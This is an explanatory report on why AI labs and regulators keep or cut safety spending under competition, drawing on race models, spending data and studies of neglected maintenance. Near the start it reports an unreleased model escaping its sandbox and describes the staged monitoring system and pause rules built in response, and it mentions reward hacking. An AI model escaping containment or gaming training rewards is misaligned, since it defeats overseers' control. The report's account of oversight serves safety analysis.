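# What keeps AI labs and regulators investing in safety when rivals press ahead and harms are distant

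## What counts as investment in safety, and how it is measured

Investment in AI safety is the money, computing power and staff time that developers and public bodies spend, and the delays they accept, to lower the chance of serious harm from AI. Most of it comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments also fund some through public safety bodies, which test, study or supervise advanced AI. These include the UK's AI Security Institute, the US centre CAISI and the European Union's AI Office.

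Competition and the distance of possible harms both push this spending down. The careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Companies also have to pay for a safety measure now, while the harm it guards against may be years away or may never come. Even if the measure prevents a catastrophe, there is no visible result to justify the expense when budgets are set.

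A stabiliser is anything that keeps safety investment from falling when rivals press ahead and harms are distant. The main candidates are companies' voluntary commitments, regulation, and companies' internal culture. The important question is whether each still holds when keeping to it requires sacrifices. To judge this, we need to know what safety investment consists of and how outsiders could tell that it had fallen.

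### The four forms

OpenAI's response to an accident in the summer of 2026 included all four. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a developer runs untested systems. The episode involved a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The full cost of the response is unknown, but experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power just to investigate.

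The company then spent computing power on prevention. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system built in stages. Detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which need more compute and review the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the monitored inference compute, meaning the compute used to run the model rather than train it.

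Staff spent time rebuilding the research environment, and responding to alarms continues to take staff time. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also accepted delays. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back.

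These forms can differ enormously in size. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), by Denain and Wu for the forecasting and data group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute at around $5 billion for 2024. Even the high estimate for the investigation is only 0.3 percent of that. The delay may well have cost far more, but no account lists it as an expense, because the loss was revenue and position the company might otherwise have had.

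### What "steady" means

Investment in safety is steady if it stays above a minimum level under pressure. In a good year, high investment is easy to mistake for steady investment.

Suppose one developer gives 8 percent of its computing power to safety in each of four years. Another gives 20 percent for two years after a frightening accident, then 3 percent for two years once a rival pulls ahead. The second developer averages 11.5 percent, so it looks better in a four-year total. But its share is lowest when competition is hardest and its models are presumably more capable than before. The first developer is steadier, and its lowest yearly share is 8 percent, compared with 3 percent for the second.

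OpenAI's effort in August 2026 was at a high level in this sense, reached weeks after an accident. It is harder to say whether there is a minimum below which the effort won't fall. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so OpenAI covers the overhead from its own resources. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. One would expect spending to erode in roughly these conditions. In November OpenAI reported that it was monitoring frontier models across most internal and external settings. This is some evidence that the effort has lasted, though it covers three months and relies on the company's own account.

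A minimum for safety investment can be set as a fixed amount or as a fixed share of a company's resources. A fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows. A fixed share grows with the company, but it may still fall behind if the dangers grow faster. Neither measure suits delay, because no sensible developer pauses for a set number of weeks each year. A steady commitment to delay has to mean that the same warning sign leads to the same pause each time, regardless of which developer is ahead.

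### Share of computing power

Computing power is probably the most informative measure, because researchers at AI labs compete for it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, often had requests refused or received too little to validate their research. This followed a "code red" over ChatGPT that chief executive Sam Altman declared in December 2025, after a strong release from Google.

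Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the account, saying that long-term, foundational research still takes the majority of the company's compute and investment. Both sides could be right, since his claim depends on what OpenAI counts as "long-term". It is also weak evidence of investment in safety. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. They found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax (22.6 percent) and Z.ai (12.3 percent). So a developer that spent nothing on safety could still truthfully say that most of its R&D compute goes to something other than finished models.

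A share also means little without its denominator. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, in millions of US dollars:

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (first three quarters of 2025) | Z.ai (first half of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | under staff | 86 | 48 |
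| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Chinese figures come from documents that the two companies had to publish when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because Epoch estimated them from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections in December 2025. Epoch calls its estimates somewhat speculative.

A company could truthfully report the same safety spending as very different percentages, depending on the total it chose for comparison. If Anthropic had used a hypothetical $205 million of computing power on safety research that year, that would be 5 percent of its R&D compute, 3 percent of all its compute and 2.1 percent of its total expenses. If its final training runs took the same fraction of R&D compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, the $205 million would equal about 52 percent of what it spent on those runs.

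When OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to safety in 2023, it did not make clear whether this meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year, according to Quartz. Fortune's sources said in 2024 that the company had come nowhere near keeping the promise. The 20 percent figure from August 2026 is a surcharge on the workloads that OpenAI monitors, not a fifth of the company's computing power.

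Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer calculations. Safety research that consists mostly of experiments would therefore make up a larger share of spending than of calculations performed.

### Headcount

Counting safety staff avoids some of this, and outsiders can attempt it from job titles and team pages. But a researcher without computing power can't do much. If a safety team met the refusals that the Irish Times describes, its headcount would stay the same while its experiments stopped.

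Headcounts also miss people the company doesn't employ. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and one of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six to work inside the company for four months, as the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The six do safety work on OpenAI's models with tools and compute that OpenAI provides. A count of OpenAI's safety employees would leave them out, even if it included the engineers in other departments who answer the monitoring alerts.

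### Share of published research

Publications, at least, are public, so anyone can count them. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) classified 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model, Gemini-Flash-3, was given each title and estimated the probabilities that the subject was safety, capabilities or something else. A title counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. The analysis then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share had changed over time.

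In the data, OpenAI's share was rising, DeepMind's seemed to be improving slightly, and Anthropic's showed what the author calls a "very robust downwards trend". These results challenge the ranking commonly held in the AI safety community, which puts Anthropic first and OpenAI and DeepMind level behind it. The author suggests that someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic afresh on their current output might rank them equally.

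The count is weak evidence of investment in safety, and the author acknowledges several of the reasons. A blog post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a paper in an index, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. Anthropic's share may have dropped only because its product teams began to publish more, while its safety work continued as before. DeepMind safety researchers the author knows seem to report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, so the count may partly reflect publication policy.

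The sample is also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten calendar years average about six a year, so in a typical year a single post can move the share by about 17 percentage points. The rounding rule discards information, since a title that the model rated 45 percent safety, 30 percent capabilities and 25 percent other would count as not safety, even though safety was the most likely label. Every item also has the same weight. The monitoring system that OpenAI announced in August 2026 required heavy engineering and has ongoing computing costs, but a count like this would include it as one blog post.

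The downward trend at Anthropic is weak evidence that spending fell, but it is a reason to ask the company for better figures.

### Delay

It is hard to work out what a developer gave up by delaying a model, even when the pause has a clear start and end. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the allocation of GPUs (the chips that do the computing) to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to company figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

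Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction therefore held back the most capable model, where the danger was thought to lie, while OpenAI kept nearly all of its chips busy. Counting idle chips would make the sacrifice look negligible. The weeks lost on Astra suggest a large one, which is probably closer to the truth for a company racing to release its best model.

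### The same team under two labels

Every measure so far assumes that one can tell safety work from other work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and counts 80 of them, or 8 percent, as safety staff. Another 40 make the model more reliable, get it to follow instructions exactly, and stop outsiders from tricking it into leaking data. The company counts these 40 as product staff because business customers want all of that. But models that ignore their instructions or that attackers can take over are also central concerns of safety research. If the company moved the 40 into its safety department, its reported safety share would rise to 12 percent, even though the same people would be doing the same work.

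Much of the work OpenAI listed in August could honestly be labeled either safety work or commercial work. The company isolated its research systems from the internet, which protects its trade secrets as well as the public. It also trained models to stop reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without achieving the intended result. Anyone who pays for a coding assistant would want that too.

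Under a strict reading of "gives up", safety investment includes only work that a developer would not have done for commercial reasons. This is right in principle but nearly useless for accounting, because nobody outside the company can see what it would have done otherwise, and its managers may not know either. It also excludes the spending most likely to survive a price war, because customers pay for it. A more workable requirement is for a company to keep its categories fixed from year to year and report transfers between them separately from new work.

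### Budget lines

An audited budget line for safety would remove a good part of this guesswork, but no frontier developer seems to have an audited record of its safety spending over time. Public safety bodies are easier to follow because governments publish budgets, although a budget doesn't show whether an office can hire the people it needs.

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending is about as detailed as the public figures get. It separates computing power from staff where it can, but has no category for safety. Denain and Wu expect stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic to yield better data on compute spending. Unless those companies choose to report safety separately, though, the new documents will improve estimates of overall spending without showing how much goes to safety. OpenAI's outside assessors won't provide that figure either, at least at first, because the company says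 they will start by examining alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

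## How competition lowers spending on safety

There are no audited figures for safety spending, so nobody can check whether it falls when a rival catches up. The argument that it does rests mainly on economic models. A laboratory game and some studies of airlines and other employers add evidence about how people and firms behave under similar pressure.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that much of the later literature builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s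 and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, regardless of the precautions the losing teams took.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

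Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n when there are n teams. The two balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

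μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, and e measures the teams' enmity. When both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. When μ is close to zero, the teams are so alike in skill that precautions decide the race, and nobody takes any.

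The risk also rises when teams know more. For the same two teams, it goes from 50 to 67 percent once each learns its own capability, and it stays at 67 percent if each can also see the other's. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risk. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions until the rival no longer gains by cutting further, which leaves little room for safety.

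When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, though teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are safest. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the formulas give a 2.1 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety in that setting, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

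The model is deliberately simple. Teams choose once, cannot buy more capability, and earn nothing extra from a safer product. It explains how sensible teams could end up taking fewer precautions than they all think are needed, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly this pressure affects real developers.

### Three uses of computing power

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition lowers spending on safety. Gan models labs that divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and safety research. At full speed, 45 percent goes to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

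The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period there is a hazard, meaning the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet:

hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The term h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. The term with k is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, so it grows with the pace. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

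Slowing down therefore gives labs more time to learn about safety before they reach each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world for longer to the models it already has. The benefit from learning is larger in the baseline, where three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half of the capability scale, which racing labs cross in about three months. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, slowing down would only add exposure.

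### Why a lab doesn't wait

According to Gan, each of three racing labs would accept one more month of delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly rates over the whole period) by at least 8.3 percentage points.

Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because a later payoff is worth less. Another 0.50 points come from the hazard externality, the danger that one lab's speed creates for the others. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so a month's delay has to bring three times the benefit to seem worthwhile. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition for a commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

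A common rule, one limit that binds every lab at once, removes the last two parts and leaves only discounting. When all labs slow down together, no lab's chance of winning the prize changes, and the labs jointly take into account all the danger to their own stakes. The table shows what happens to the takeoff period when each force is present or absent.

| | Capability research, share of compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
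|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37 months follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates. At 0.06 percent, the common rule comes close to a halt in capability research. The takeoff still ends in under six years, because computing power doubles every six months in the model and even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

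The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the hazard externality can be removed. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger needs a much smaller reward to speed up.

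These percentages need care because nobody measured the strength of the contest. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose the contest strength that would make them do so. Gan therefore attributes to the contest everything that discounting and shared risk don't explain. The exercise does show that if the danger is as high as 75 percent, discounting and shared risk alone are far from enough to make labs race that hard.

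The 75 percent and the 18 months are scenario assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69 percent when it is counted first and 20 percent when it is counted second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although not for a takeoff at full speed. The calibration fails below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and shared risk would already push labs past the assumed 50 percent. The 69 months are therefore the output of one scenario, and the direction of the result is more reliable than the number.

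### How much a higher safety share achieves

In the model, making every lab spend more on safety without changing the race itself could achieve less than hoped, for two reasons.

One is diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of a lab's learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, while the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

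Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent quadruples the computing power. The square root of 4 is 2, and learning becomes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 times as fast.

The other reason is that labs respond by shifting compute to capability research. With learning at 1.5 times the baseline speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 51.1 percent if labs kept capability research at half their compute. But each month of speed now adds less danger, so racing labs raise capability research to 78.1 percent of their compute. The risk then falls only to 59.1 percent, so a third of the potential reduction is lost.

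A safety share of 25 percent makes learning about 1.6 times as fast. Racing labs then put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, so the risk falls only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also limited their speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent. By this logic, an arrangement that audits safety but doesn't limit speed, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, can lower the risk without slowing anyone.

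In that last race, the labs spend 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on capability research, which leaves nothing for customers. The model allows this because revenue from customers doesn't count towards a lab's payoff. A real developer has to pay its bills and would presumably speed up less, so the model probably exaggerates the offset. The square-root rule is also an assumption. Still, the example shows why a company's safety share can mislead when read in isolation. A rise from 5 to 25 percent would look like a major change in an annual report, but how much risk it removed would depend on what the company did with the rest of its chips.

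### When only one lab slows down

If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the share that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similarly small fraction of what a common limit would. If one lab cuts to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

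Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. They model firms that split limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should respond by slowing down, and all of them may end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing when rivals cannot see what the company is doing internally.

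In Gan's model, when one lab shows slight restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times a lab's other value, which is exactly the model's baseline. With five labs, the threshold rises to fifteen times that value. Nobody has measured this ratio, so it is unclear whether rivals would follow a careful company's example or take advantage of its restraint.

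In both models, labs shift towards speed as competitors are added. In Gan's calibration, two racing labs devote 11 percent of compute to capability research, with a 53 percent risk. With four or five labs, the share rises to the 95 percent maximum and the risk to 81 percent. Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power and that adding labs does not change the industry's danger at a given research share. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and find the same shift.

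In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even a very great danger would not frighten every company into stopping. A company deciding whether to deploy now or wait while a rival presses on would suffer as much from a catastrophe caused by the rival's system as from one caused by its own. That harm therefore cancels out when the company compares its options, leaving only the advantage of being first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a related result, that firms keep racing once there are more than a certain number of them, even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good.

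The danger of a catastrophe can restrain AI companies only if each believes that its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which the rival will deploy no matter what the company does, so holding back does not reduce the risk. In Gan's model, each lab creates part of the danger, so a lab that slows down reduces it. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice made before a race begins, where mutual restraint can hold if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, high risk likewise rules out perpetual racing.

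Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability raises the risk, because labs can see when the race is close. Sharing capability research seems to have a different effect. Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

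### People playing the race

All these models assume that companies calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending each time, so players couldn't plan for the last move. Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent did, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

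The winner, however, could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe every time.

The data did not support the main hypotheses, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe frequently in every version, and they were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

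In analyses that the researchers added afterwards, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the full statistical models, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe, with the other variables at their reference values. Players who began with an Unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

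The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one model, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In another model it was not significant (p = 0.113). For players whose own last choice had been Unsafe, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction. The finding is exploratory and worth testing again, but it is not established.

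The game is also limited as evidence about competition, because every participant was in a race and there was no group without a rival for comparison. The setback hurt only the player who took the risks, so the game leaves out the hazard externality. The experiment does suggest that people in a race may watch each other more closely than they watch the danger. If managers behave similarly, a rival's rushed release could affect a lab's safety budget more than a new estimate of the risk would.

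*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game and extended it to up to five players. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. The results concern those models and prompts, and add little to the evidence about companies.

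### Firms that are short of money

Competition can also affect safety by weakening a firm's finances. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly if they were small. That is a correlation, and poor management could cause both low profits and accidents.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw come closer to isolating the effect of money. They compared firms' finances with their workers' injury rates, using several methods to separate causation from correlation. Injury rates rose with debt and after negative shocks to cash flow. They also fell after positive shocks, which is hard to explain by bad management.

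Managers can postpone AI safety research, like maintenance and training, without any visible loss that quarter. The comparison is imperfect because workplace injuries happen often enough for firms to learn the consequences of neglect, while there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Leading AI developers have also raised enormous sums. But a company with plenty of cash can still be short of chips, and OpenAI's researchers already compete for computing credits. These studies make it plausible that safety teams would lose resources in such a shortage, but they don't show that this has happened.

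### When safety sells

The main objection to this argument is that customers want products that work. A coding assistant that deletes files or leaks passwords will lose business, so competition may force a developer to spend more on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts much of this. For many types of accident, fierce competition should lead developers to spend a good deal on safety.

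Competition can hasten or delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a model in which safety can either help or hinder performance. Developers buy computing power and divide it between the two. Performance decides who wins. Safety, which the model measures as the odds against a disaster, follows the formula

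safety = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is the compute spent on safety, p is the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive safety research is. The important term is θ, the strength of the trade-off. If it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe, and the developer pays what the literature calls a safety tax. If only safe systems sell, θ can be close to zero or even negative. Self-driving cars are the paper's example, since few people would buy one that was fast and unreliable.

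Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and that a developer doubles both budgets. If θ is 0.5, the odds against a disaster rise by 19 percent. If θ is 1, they stay the same. If θ is 2, they fall by 29 percent, even though the developer spends twice as much on safety. The mathematics was too complex for general proofs, so the researchers checked their broader claims by solving the model for many sets of values.

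So the objection is right if θ is low, and the available evidence suggests that θ varies with the type of harm. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpful and harmless language models improve with size in similar ways. That is encouraging about offensive or dangerous replies, which users can see. But OpenAI pays for its new monitoring itself, and customers don't check for the escape of an internal model before buying a subscription.

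*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to address catastrophic risks because the race for market share leaves little room for it, even though it might serve their long-term interests. The paper cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are anecdotes, and companies with good records generate fewer of them, so they cannot show how common the problem is. They are, however, what one would expect if competition rewarded only the safety that buyers notice.

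Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. If there are only a few, they may use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, but with many firms the extra resources increase the risk.

Subsidizing the most careful company does not reliably improve safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowers safety overall. If the careful developer differs from a rival in fearing disaster more, giving it cheap compute can push the rival to put less effort into safety in order to keep up, and the careful developer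 may be unable to offset the added risk.

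## Why distant harms are underfunded, and what accidents change

Even without competition, a company might spend too little on safety because the harms are distant. It would still have to decide whether a harm that may come in ten years justifies an expense this year, and a government faces the same choice.

### The investment test

The standard test is to spend the money if

reduction in probability × size of the loss ÷ (1 + r)^t > cost

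where t is the number of years until the loss and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which the decision-maker marks down future money for each year of waiting.

Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million. Without it, there is a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion loss in ten years. The measure cuts that chance to 1.8 percent, which reduces the expected loss by $200 million (0.2 percent of $100 billion). A company that discounts at 10 percent a year values that reduction at $77 million today and rejects the measure. A government that discounts at 3 percent values it at $149 million and accepts the measure. The measure is worth funding only at discount rates below about 7.2 percent, so the company and the government can disagree about the spending even if they agree on every fact about the danger.

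The date of the loss matters as much as the discount rate. At 10 percent, the measure would pass if the loss were due within about seven years, so a manager who expects dangerous AI in five years will approve a budget that one who expects it in fifteen will refuse. Discounting hardly matters when the danger is very close, which is why it explained so little of the labs' reluctance to wait in Gan's model, where the race lasts only 18 months.

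The person who decides may also count less than the full $200 million, because managers and politicians often leave before a distant harm would arrive. A manager with a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year has a 35 percent chance of still being in the job after ten years. If the manager cares only about losses that happen before they leave, the measure is worth $52 million to them, even at the low discount rate of 3 percent.

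The 2 percent is also an estimate, and a manager who thinks the true figure is 1 percent will value the measure at half as much. Finally, much of the loss may fall on outsiders. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it might bear only a fifth of a $100 billion loss, and a purely self-interested company would ignore the rest.

| How the decision-maker reckons | Value today of the $100 million measure |
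|---|---|
| 3 percent discount rate, whole loss counted | $149 million |
| 10 percent discount rate, whole loss counted | $77 million |
| 3 percent, counting only losses during the manager's tenure | $52 million |
| 3 percent, with the original danger put at 1 percent | $74 million |
| 3 percent, counting a fifth of the loss | $30 million |
| 3 percent, with short tenure, the lower danger and a fifth of the loss combined | $5 million |

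The inputs are invented, but the last row shows how modest adjustments can have a large effect when multiplied together. The person who has to approve a safety measure can see it as a waste of 95 percent of the money, even when it is clearly worth buying for society.

But disputed probabilities don't always reduce spending. If the manager put the danger at 3 percent, the measure would be worth $116 million even at the 10 percent discount rate. Uncertainty leads to underfunding mainly when those who want to spend have to prove their case while opponents can wait. The test also treats a catastrophe as an ordinary cash loss, but a company that feared for its survival might pay well above the expected value to avoid one.

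### Prevention that nobody sees

Organisations neglect even some preventive work that pays for itself many times over within a year. Repenning and Sterman (2001) tried to explain why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, using more than a dozen detailed case studies of firms in industries such as cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors.

In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, including the condition of the machines and the training of the staff. Capability declines unless people spend time maintaining it. A manager who is behind on a target can tell staff to skip maintenance and training. Output rises at once because those hours go into production, while capability takes months or years to decline. They call this interval a "grace period". When it ends, machines break down more often,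 and repairs take up the hours needed for maintenance. This leads to more breakdowns and even less maintenance, a cycle they call the capability trap.

Managers caught in the trap tend to learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a manager demands six more hours of production per person each week. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and the other four by skipping training and process improvement. The manager sees only that output has risen by six hours' worth and concludes that people had been slacking, which overstates the effect of harder work by a factor of three. Promotions go to people who rescue failing projects. The paper's title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company, whose colleagues had prevented trouble and so had no rescues to point to.

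The chemicals company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less. Its mechanics were too busy with repairs to prevent the next breakdown. The company had staff play a simulation of a plant, in which planned maintenance made results worse before improving them. Direct maintenance costs then fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that had not.

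BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same simulation. Maintenance costs rose 30 percent in the first six months, but annual pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent $5,000 and took two weeks to stop the wasteful burning of butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years.

No plausible discount rate explains those eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute them to the staff's belief that they had no time or resources for improvement. Their evidence is limited because plants were not randomly assigned to the program, and better-run plants may have joined first. Lima had no comparison group. The mechanism is still plausible for AI developers, who can move computing power from safety research to a product launch and see the benefit within weeks. Neglect of safety research may also go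 unnoticed for longer than neglect of maintenance in a factory, because its effects are harder to count than broken pumps.

### What voters reward

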